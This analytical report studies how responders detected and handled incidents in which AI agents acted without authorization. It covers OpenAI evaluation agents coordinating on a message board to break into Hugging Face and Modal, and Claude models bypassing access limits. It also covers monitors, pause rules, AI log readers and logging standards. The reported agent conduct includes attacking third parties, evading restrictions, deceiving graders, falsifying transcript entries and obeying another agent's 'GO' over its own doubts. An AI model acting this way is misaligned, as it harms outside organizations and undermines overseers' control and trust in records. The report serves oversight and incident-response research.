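The last column below is analysis based on OpenAI's account, and the company has not classified its mistakes this way. The column uses the three levels of situation awareness, plus a category for information that someone had but the decision-makers did not.

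| Date | What staff had to go on | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Board activity and forbidden internet access | Not passed on; perhaps also misunderstood |
| 27 June | A network scan, traced to agents using the board | Not projected forward |
| 5–6 July | Administrator-level compromise of the package service | Misunderstood, and earlier knowledge not passed on |
| 7 July | A rebuilt service with known routes closed | Not projected forward |
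| 8–18 July | No recorded alert about the agents | Signal missing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement | Not connected with OpenAI's own agents |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Noticed, but its full meaning was unclear until the next day |

The decision on 27 June is easier to criticize in hindsight. ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so a network scan could have looked like part of the task. But the responders had worked out which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were using the package service to move through the network. They don't seem to have estimated where the agents could get to if the run continued. The report doesn't give their reasons, though, so they may have made an estimate and judged the risk acceptable.

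Cris Thomas, a security advocate quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI*, blames the people who decided "it was safe to keep running after the warning signs started flashing". His criticism of that decision is fair, but OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization, so the responders had no earlier breach of this kind to compare it with.

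The failure on 5 July is harder to excuse. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen activity on it in May, yet the leaders of the response did not know it existed. Similarly, the lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island before the accident there. When the retailer's engineer opens an incident, her screen should show earlier alerts about the same agent or model, what the previous responder concluded and why they let it run. Leaving this information in a closed ticket is much less useful, because she may not know to search for it.

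Responders on 5 July also seem to have treated the compromise mainly as a break-in that they could fix by closing the route the intruder had used. That may have been a natural reading, since even after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI at first understood the events primarily as a security issue, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. OpenAI concluded only later that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

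According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the service cleared the messages, but only as a side effect. The research model had also gone through training while the board and the unintended internet access were available. Whatever it had learned about using them was in its weights, which the rebuild did not change. The best evidence of what it had learned was how the agents had behaved in May and June.

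On 6 July, before the evaluations resumed and less than 12 hours after the rebuilt service came online, the service logged three failed attempts to reach outside addresses. A responder could have taken these as proof that the new controls worked or as a sign that agents were still looking for a way out, and both readings were correct. It is unclear from the report whether anyone looked at the attempts at the time, but a display that counted them only as successful blocks would have encouraged the first reading.

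From 8 July, the main problem was that no alert reached anyone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI's existing software for monitoring its models' chain of thought did not run on these evaluations. The evidence was plain in the traces, where one agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

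Another agent had doubts about running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. It went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. A responder who traced that instruction would have found that it came from an agent with no authority to give it. A view that covered only one agent's instructions and memory files would have left out the "GO", so the responder would have needed to treat the board as part of every participating agent's state.

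OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face by comparing records. Two companies had found the same credentials, server name and outside account in separate investigations, so OpenAI could see that the events were probably related without interpreting any agent's reasoning. It could have made the comparison sooner if it had known on 17 July that it had records to compare.

### A rule that favours pausing

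OpenAI says in its technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post from the same day that they "should" have. The company has changed its monitoring and what responders must do after an alert.

OpenAI's monitors now examine the available reasoning, tool actions and sequence of activity for signs such as deception, data theft or attempts to bypass security controls. The company requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the more capable Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

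| Step | OpenAI's rule or plan | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notify staff | Within 30 minutes after the monitor surfaces concerning activity | A goal |
| Page responders | At any hour, for the most severe alerts | In place |
| Pause the activity | If responders can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false | Expected of responders |
| Halt runs by workload, agent type or evaluation | One tool for the whole company | In development |
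| End a run automatically | If paged staff don't respond within a short time | In development |

If both time limits are met, responders should pause a dangerous run within an hour of the monitor detecting it. On 19 July, the deadline would have been 13:03, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. But the alert that day was about unusual account activity, and responders connected it to ExploitGym only later. They couldn't have paused the right runs until they knew which ones were responsible. A tool that halts runs by type has the same limitation, so the alert should name the run, its model and its owner.

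Before the rebuild, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package service, so it was probably hard to tell from the service's records which agent had done what. If each run had its own credential, the operator's screen could show the run's name automatically.

The pause rule also reverses the default. Staff now have to stop a run unless they can show that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June they continued the run unless they saw a reason to stop it. In signal detection terms, the new rule shifts responders' bias towards stopping but doesn't make them better at telling dangerous runs from harmless ones.

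That can still be a good trade. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, B the cost of the breach that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing a harmless run. Pausing costs less on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If a breach does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless pause, responders should pause whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 0.1%. Delaying an internal evaluation by a few hours rarely matters enough to change that. The decision is less clear for the retailer's engineer, because stopping halfway through a change to the billing software could itself do damage.

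The new rule's effect depends on what counts as a false alert. The responders on 27 June confirmed that the scan had happened and apparently judged it acceptable. If "false" can mean "real but acceptable", the new rule would have let them make the same decision. OpenAI is developing triggers based on severity, including for attempts to get past a boundary and for unauthorized coordination between agents. Written triggers like these would make it harder to dismiss an alert like the one on 27 June, when the agents were doing both.

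### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current monitor had been running, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That timing is plausible because the page would have had to arrive by 04:38 on 10 July, when agents had already been on the internet for more than two days and had been using the new message board for a day and a half.

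At 08:30 on 9 July, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. A page that only just met OpenAI's description of "more than a day" would have come about 20 hours later, too late to prevent that break-in. OpenAI doesn't say which action would have set off the alarm, so the page might have come early enough to prevent both intrusions or only the second.

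It is also unclear whether the monitor would have recognized the activity. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used findings from its investigation of this incident to improve the monitor's recall, the share of bad behaviour it catches. The company doesn't say whether the monitor it now uses on live runs includes the same improvements. If it does, detecting this incident is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a new one.

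Some evidence suggests a less specialized monitor would also have noticed. The agents wrote openly about attacking a third party and deceiving the software that graded them. They sometimes tried to alter their outputs and message logs, but OpenAI found no attempt that changed the logs its monitors use. Baker and colleagues' monitor, which also read a model's reasoning, caught most of the model's cheating on programming tasks.

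A monitor that catches the incident must also avoid paging staff about too many harmless runs. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. Suppose the monitor covers a million harmless runs a month. If it wrongly pages staff about one run in 10,000, they get 100 false pages a month and spend up to 50 hours on them. At one in 1,000, they get about 33 false pages a day and could start to dismiss them, the way the crew at Three Mile Island dismissed the hot drain pipe.

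The claim about paging therefore looks reasonable, but a page might not have prevented the breach. Two weeks before the breach, staff received an alert, found the message board and let the run continue. A page on 8 July would have helped only if it had led them to decide differently, so the pause rule is at least as important as the monitor.

OpenAI could test the two together. It could stop adjusting the monitor, then run it on incidents it was not adjusted for, mixed with a large number of harmless runs. It could then measure the share of incidents caught, the number of false pages and the time from the first relevant action to the page. OpenAI could also send some of these pages to on-call staff without telling them which were drills, to learn how often they paused the run.

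### Anthropic's longer delays

Like OpenAI, Anthropic found such activity late. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

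Anthropic withholds some details of these cases, partly at the request of the organizations involved. The delays are clearer for four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three by the next day.

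Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January. The first review missed the transcripts of that incident, and Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for outside investigators.

| Incident | Time from the action to its discovery | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Nine days | An alert about other activity, then matching credentials |
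| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | 85 to 114 days | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's January incident | At least six months | A search for transcripts to share |

Anthropic's figures are ranges because only the months of its incidents are known. The companies found their incidents in different ways, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's monitoring was ten times worse than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents caused an outage and then set off a security alert on the company's own network. Anthropic's models reached the internet because an outside partner had set up the evaluation incorrectly, and at least two of the affected organizations had not noticed the access either.

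Anthropic took months to start looking for the first three incidents, then found them in about a day. The transcripts already contained the evidence, so a more detailed record would not have helped. The January incident shows a different weakness. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts that it believed might involve internet access, but that selection was incomplete. OpenAI had a similar gap when its monitors did not run on ExploitGym. An operator's screen that reports "no alerts" should therefore also show which runs are being monitored.

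Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again is reassuring, but as with OpenAI's monitor, it is weaker evidence that the search works than finding a previously unknown one.

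Even OpenAI's one-hour target would be too slow for some of the actions in the October account. Pausing an agent doesn't withdraw a form it has already submitted to a government website. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks the action in real time, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the responder's half-hour to decide, but it also ends some legitimate tasks by mistake. It makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo, while pausing the agent and paging someone may be enough for a scan of an internal network.

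## Using AI to read agent logs: the METR and Redwood investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how outside researchers used AI agents to read the records of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, and where this went wrong. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, with about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, far more than they could read themselves. They ran most of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

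### How long one transcript takes to read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Take one of two million tokens. At about 0.75 English words per token, it has 1.5 million words, and a person who reads 250 words a minute needs

1,500,000 / 250 = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

Reading one such transcript would take a person two and a half working weeks. If the three investigators had each read for 12 hours a day, they would have finished two between them in their six days. Reading 1,300 would take one person about 65 years. These estimates are rough, because code and machine output have fewer words per token but take longer to understand.

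By the third visit, OpenAI had raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could in principle process 1,300 transcripts of this length in under seven minutes. The retailer's agent has a much shorter trace, but the engineer could still read only about 2,500 words of it in ten minutes.

### What the analysis agents did

The investigators ran 12 sweeps through the full set of transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as trying to alert a human. GPT-5.6 Sol listed the most relevant entries in each stretch of text, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up what it found. The random sample matters because the top-rated entries are the most striking cases and may not be typical.

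Wijk and colleagues say that without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. But the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, that is more than 33 hours of reading. The reports were also often hard to follow and did not highlight the main findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the sweeps. They spot-checked what they could and otherwise had to defer to the agents.

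They caught some mistakes only after a while. The remedies below are suggestions based on their account:

| What an analysis agent did | What could have exposed it sooner |
|---|---|
| Left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart | A count of the records it read, beside the number available |
| Reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist | A link from each difference to the entries behind it |
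| Described a malicious code change without making clear that it was deceptive | The change itself, beside the innocent description its author gave it |

The last mistake was typical, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This could easily happen with the retailer's agent. If the agent wrote that it had to edit the deployment settings to finish the library change, a summary might report that the agent "made the necessary deployment edits". The engineer would then mistake the agent's own claim for independent confirmation that the edits were necessary.

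GPT-5.6 Sol also powered some of the agents under investigation. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected it. A model from another developer would be more independent, though it might adopt the agent's viewpoint just as readily. Better prompts helped somewhat, but Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

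### Checking the record before the summary

The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, which came from a search for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this set left out, they drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter. It then supplied roughly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

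With the larger set, an analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in this set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts at about 94.6%, so "well over 95%" is slightly more than the sample alone supports. The check was still valuable, because a summary of the first 285 transcripts could have been just as fluent while missing most of the activity. The retailer's engineer could do a small version of this check by picking three changed files and looking for the tool call that changed each one. If she can't find one, the trace is incomplete or something else is writing to the folder.

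The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints it, and estimated the times in between by counting messages. If an agent saw the clock at 14:00 and again 20 messages later at 14:10, the method puts the fifth message at 14:02:30. But if the first command after 14:00 ran for eight minutes, the fifth message actually came after 14:08.

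In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. Estimating times would have been unnecessary if every action had a timestamp, and a responder has no time to do it during an incident.

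Wijk and colleagues report that some of the transcripts contained falsified entries. OpenAI says in its technical report that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors see. An AI reader may repeat a false entry as confidently as a true one. The record should therefore show which system wrote each entry, and the facts operators use to decide whether to stop an agent should come from a system the agent cannot write to.

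### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Researchers have separately tested whether models can find mistakes in agent traces. An early benchmark, *TRAIL* (2025), has 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors. The best model at the time, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. That score is now out of date, and Patronus AI's official leaderboard for the benchmark doesn't cover newer models because its latest entries date from May 2025.

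Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) report more recent results with GPT-5.4 in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They work for Deepchecks and were testing its evaluation framework.

| How GPT-5.4 read the trace | Research tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| Step by step, in the Deepchecks framework | 61.6% | 63.8% |

Each percentage is the share of reported errors that match a human annotation in both place and type. The same model did far better when it judged each step separately, so how a team uses a model can matter more than which model it chooses. However, this measure doesn't count missed errors, so a model that correctly reported one error and missed five would score 100%.

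Reading single steps also misses some problems. In one run, an agent had to find two figures in a video and invented them. Checks on each step caught a malformed tool call and the invented answer, but missed that the agent had never found relevant evidence and had kept repeating failed attempts. A check on the whole run caught the lack of evidence and the repetition but missed the malformed call, which is why the framework uses both kinds of check.

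Organizing the log helps too. In *CodeTracer* (2026), models located errors substantially better with a structured trace than with raw logs. Even then, Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest recall, found only 55% of the relevant steps, and about 60% of the steps it flagged were irrelevant. Models also have difficulty finding the one critical step. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), newer models averaged 40% to 44% accuracy at this task, even though an answer up to three steps too early counted as correct. Their accuracy was only 13% to 26% on one set of programming tasks.

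Part of the difficulty is that a failed run contains many harmless oddities. In *From Anomalies to Failures*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate anomalies, which merely look irregular, from errors, which contribute to the failure. In the retailer's run, a command repeated four times would be an anomaly and a lost prohibition might be an error. Their tool links each error to the failure it helped cause and estimates whether fixing that error alone would have prevented it. It beat two leading coding agents by an average of nine points on a lenient score and five on a strict one. However, AI agents wrote the reference answers, and Yang and colleagues kept only the 100 of 150 traces on which two of those agents agreed, so the test leaves out the most disputed cases, which may be the ones a responder needs most help with.

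Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, has seen the same weakness in live systems. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Palcuie says Claude is superhuman at observing logs and traces but weak at telling causation from correlation. According to a summary of The Register's report on the talk, Claude mistook a broken cache for a capacity shortage. A broken cache makes servers repeat work they would normally skip, so the load rises much as it would with more customers. Adding servers might relieve the load without fixing the cache.

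### AI readers in live incidents

Companies that use AI to investigate their own incidents report large time savings. In July, before anyone had connected the break-in with OpenAI, Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of days. A person spending 15 seconds on each action would need about 71 hours. Hugging Face doesn't say how many mistakes the agents made.

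An employee who worked on the investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in the log with a setting that made the command only simulate its action. A summary that listed the commands without this setting would have greatly overstated the damage.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The METR and Redwood investigators hit similar filters until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. A team should find out before an incident whether its chosen model will process such a log.

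*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a faster case at Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and an AI agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with each claim linked to the query that produced it. The agent has read-only access to the company's cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. For ambiguous judgements, the system queries models from three providers and gathers more evidence if their answers differ.

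Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out every competing explanation, but its diagnosis still left two possible causes, a software bug and a capacity problem. The engineer on call had to decide which to act on. This division of work seems sensible, although the post gives no figure for how often the agent's diagnoses are right.

AI log readers may be better suited to routine failures because people can easily test the diagnosis. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer asks Claude why about 44 tests have stopped running, and Claude finds that they disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag that morning. The timing shows only a correlation, but turning the flag off would show whether it was the cause.

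These accounts come from companies describing their own tools, so they probably favour successes. Results on ITBench-AA, a benchmark of reliability work, are less flattering. In a mid-2026 post on Hugging Face, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47% at $5.38 a task, while Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, scored 37% at 14 cents a task. The laboratories have released stronger models since, so current scores may be higher.

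### How a trace changes an AI reader's judgement

People who saw more of an AI's reasoning often became more willing to accept its answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that some AI reviewers became less willing. They had five models review an assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each restaurant had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half the recommendations failed one requirement, and a customer review on the screen always revealed the failure. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of its checking and the labels on the reviews, and collected 4,551 judgements.

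In this study, a hit means rejecting a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm means rejecting a right one. These are the pooled results when the reviews had no label to show which restaurant they described:

| Assistant's account of its work | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
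| Detailed, with an extra claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The models caught almost every error throughout. A detailed account mainly made them more likely to reject the assistant's recommendations, including correct ones. For every 500 wrong and 500 right recommendations, it led them to catch about seven more errors and reject about 105 more good answers. Chen and colleagues calculate that this is worthwhile only if a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed break-in could easily do more harm than that, but a responder who gets this many false alarms may stop reading them.

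Labelling each review with its restaurant cut false alarms sharply. With the most elaborate account, the rate fell from 96% to 65% for Qwen3 and from 58% to 30% for Gemma 3. Some of the rejections without labels were reasonable, because a model can't verify a recommendation if it can't tell which restaurant a complaint concerns. But even with labels, three of the five models rejected more good answers as the account grew longer, while the two Claude models changed little.

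Low confidence helped identify mistakes for only some models. Gemma 3's confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it correctly accepted an answer and 76 when it wrongly rejected one. Qwen3's averaged about 94 or 95 in both cases, so a team could not have used confidence to filter out its mistakes.

The study doesn't show how these models handle a hidden error, because the evidence was always in view. The decisive line in an agent's trace may be one of thousands, and the results on locating errors suggest that models often miss it in a trace that long.

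### When a summary helps, and what it must link to

An AI summary is most useful to a responder on questions whose answers are in the record and can be checked in seconds, such as which folders the agent wrote to. Why it wrote there is usually harder to establish, and when it is, the summary should offer possible causes with the evidence for and against each.

Each claim in a summary needs a link to the original log entry, not to another summary. The link should open the entry with the steps around it, since Wijk and colleagues found messages and snippets of reasoning hard to interpret without context. A claim about what the agent changed should also link to a measurement of the affected system. A link to a query, as in Kiro's system, lets an operator check where a number came from, but she still has to judge whether the number supports the conclusion.

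The summary should also list what the AI reader did not read. A line such as "412 of 412 steps read; subagent's trace unavailable" would show the engineer that the subagent could have done something the summary leaves out. As with compaction, the record should name the model that wrote the summary.

Even a good diagnosis can come too late. If the engineer had waited as long as Kiro's engineer did, the retailer's release would have gone out more than three minutes before she had an answer. This is another reason to hold the release and pause the agent before waiting for an explanation. The team can run a drill to find out how much to rely on the explanation. They can plant a false claim in the summary, link it to an entry that contradicts it, and count how many engineers open the link.

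## Record formats, legal duties and a worked incident screen

European law will soon require automatic logs for some AI systems, and software makers have begun to agree on a common format for recording what agents do. Both give a team a reason to keep better records, but they don't specify what a responder should be able to find in ten minutes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The strictest record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which Annex I covers. A coding agent that edits a retailer's billing software probably falls under neither annex, so these duties may never bind the retailer. They are still a useful benchmark because they specify what a person overseeing an AI system should be able to do.

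| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (the developer) | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer (the organization using the system) | Assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

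Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider decides which events are relevant. A log could arguably comply without recording what an agent's context window contained or what compaction removed from it.

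The European Commission's *Article 14* is closer to what a responder needs. It requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may achieve little, since messages telling participants in the vehicle experiments to check the display carefully did not make them more accurate.

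Overseers must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. For the retailer's agent, killing the process may not be enough, because the next release would still include any half-finished change. A safe stop would also have to hold the release.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, and to inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. If they identify a serious incident, they must report it immediately.

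Anthropic discovered its January incident in August. If it had kept transcripts for only the six-month minimum in activemind.legal's *Article 19* and in Article 26, the evidence would have been gone by the end of July. The Act requires a longer period if the system's purpose calls for it, but a company trying to minimize costs will probably treat six months as enough.

A company that keeps logs may still be unable to find them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

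None of these duties applies yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For Annex I systems, the date is 2 August 2028.

The technical standards that will fill in the details are also unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, went out for comment in May. The German engineering association VDE lists events for deployer monitoring among the draft's topics. A related international standard had reached its final draft by June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). A draft on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), followed in September.

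### OpenTelemetry's fields for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for the data programs report about themselves. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. When an agent runs, the software can create one span for the whole run and another for each model call and tool use.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields for running an agent, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines those for its tools. Each field has a requirement level:

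| Level | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, such as running a tool; for agent spans, also the AI provider |
| Required when available or applicable | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model requested; type of error |
| Recommended | Model that replied, number of tokens used, tool name, identifier of the tool call |
| Opt-in | System instructions, messages to and from the model, tool definitions, tool arguments, tool results |

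Most of what a responder needs is in the last row. With the default settings, the retailer's record could show that a tool called "edit_file" ran at 14:00:20 and finished without an error, but not which file it edited. The engineer could see that the agent was busy but could not tell that it was working in the deployment folder.

OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default because it is often large and likely to contain private data. For live systems where size or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. The spring 2026 version still listed a common way to record those references as future work. A team that follows this advice therefore has to make sure its dashboard can open the stored content and the on-call engineer has permission to read it at night.

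The opt-in field for input messages is especially valuable because it holds what the software sent to the model, in order. Operators can use it to check whether the user's prohibition was still in the context window at step 400. But the conventions allow software to filter or shorten these messages, so an instruction missing from the record may still have reached the model.

The format is still changing. OpenTelemetry labels all its generative AI fields "Development", and in June 2026 it moved them to a separate repository. That repository had no official release as of 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to these conventions in five consecutive versions, including the renaming of the AI provider field from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name".

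Existing software is supposed to keep sending the old names until someone switches it over, so two parts of the same system can use different names for the same thing. An engineer who searches for one name could miss the records that use the other. The team should pin the version in advance and run a test search after every upgrade.

### What neither of them covers

The company newsletter TinyFish points out that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorized it to act. The list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* confirms that there is no field for whether a policy allowed a tool call or whether a person approved it. The list also has no field for compaction, so a record can show every model call without marking where a summary replaced the user's instructions.

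*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that the logs companies keep to comply with the Act, which record inputs, outputs and tool calls, miss failures in how people delegate work to AI and oversee it.

Compared with the six questions a responder has to answer, the gaps look like this:

| The responder's question | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
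| What is it doing? | Relevant events, chosen by the provider | Tool name; arguments only if someone turns them on |
| Since when? | No general rule on timestamps | Start and end of each operation |
| On whose instruction? | Not specified | Text of messages, if turned on; no field for who authorized the action |
| What has it changed? | Not specified | The tool's reply, if turned on; no separate measurement |
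| What will it do next? | Not specified | A newer "plan" operation; no field for pending actions |
| Can I stop it? | Yes, with a halt in a safe state | Outside its scope |

Neither OpenTelemetry nor Article 14 limits how long it may take to find an answer. A company could keep every field for years and still need an hour to find the one that matters. OpenTelemetry is a data format, so a time limit would be out of place in it. Article 14 could have included one, but a single number would suit few of the systems it covers. The retailer has to set its own limit, based on the time between an alert and the next release.

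### A first screen for the retailer's agent

The screen below is an untested worked example. At 14:01:25, the agent has reached step 412 and a monitoring rule has just paged the engineer. The top line shows the job, its owner, the model's exact version, any earlier alerts, and the time of the next release (14:11:00, in 9 minutes and 35 seconds).

| Field | What the engineer sees | Where the software gets it |
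|---|---|---|
| Current action | Step 412: edit to the region settings, sent 14:01:20; no effect measured yet | Tool log, with arguments turned on |
| Standing instructions | "Leave the deployment settings alone": user, step 3; missing since the summary at step 390 | Saved history, compared with the current context window |
| Last departure from plan | Step 400, 14:00:20: first write outside the billing code | Tool log, compared with the folders this job may change |
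| Changes made | Billing code: 37 files. Deployment folder: 4 files changed, 5 writes requested. Measured 14:01:22 | Comparison with the last saved version |
| Permissions | Can write to both folders and start subagents. Source: default job template | Access settings of each system |
| Next planned action | Agent's own plan: "update the release script". Running: one subagent. Queued: one test run | Plan file; list of processes and queued jobs |
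| How to stop | Hold release. Pause agent and subagent. Restore deployment folder to 13:40 | Release system, process controls, version control |

The evidence for these fields is uneven.

Nobody seems to have tested separately whether showing the current action helps. Even the plainer displays in the vehicle experiments included the agent's proposal, so those experiments can't show what would happen without it. The line puts "no effect measured yet" beside the command because of the relief valve light at Three Mile Island. If the agent is only reading or waiting, the line should also show the last action that changed something outside the agent, because without that the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" would have looked idle for 81 turns.

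The screen's line on standing instructions is based on the compaction experiments, in which agents deleted emails much more often after the summary had lost the user's rule. No experiment has shown that people diagnose an agent faster or better when a screen shows that a rule is missing from the summary.

A departure is the step at which the run last left its permitted scope. The house-price experiments support including this field, because a message about the unusual apartment removed most of the harm that came from showing people the model's workings. The software can only flag departures it has a rule for, so it can detect that a folder is off limits but not that a calculation inside the billing code is wrong. It also shows one line for all five writes. If each write set off its own alarm, the operator would get five in the first minute, which is half the control-room limit of about ten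 in ten minutes.

Studies of agent traces most directly support showing measured changes beside the requested ones. The evidence is the shopping-cart error with Magentic-UI and the bugs people found with AgentStepper's history of code changes. Both studies were very small, and AgentStepper's other features may have helped people find the bugs.

No finding supports displaying the permissions field, so the case for it rests on two incidents. Replit's agent could reach production data, and OpenAI's responders had to deal with a credential that many workloads shared. The field could be clutter on the first screen, and it would be the first to remove if a test showed that engineers ignored it.

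Evidence on showing the agent's next action is mixed. More transparency improved the ship navigators' awareness, but the crews at Halden performed no better with the start-up agent and its displays. The plan is also the agent's own account, which may be unreliable if the agent has strayed, so the screen keeps it separate from the running processes and queued jobs, which the software can check.

One real success supports the stop controls: Summer Yue regained control of her inbox by killing the processes. Nobody has tested where on a screen the controls should go. Holding the release comes first because it gives the engineer more time without interfering with the agent. That time matters because more transparent displays did not protect people from the effects of time pressure. The retailer also needs its own deadline for pausing. Under a rule like OpenAI's, which gives responders 30 minutes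 to show that an alert is false, the deadline would fall 20 minutes after the release.

### What moves to the second layer

Everything else is one click away: the full trace, the agent's chain of thought, the complete compaction summary, the subagent's trace, stored memory, and any summary written by another AI. Clicking a line on the first screen opens the log entry it is based on and the surrounding steps.

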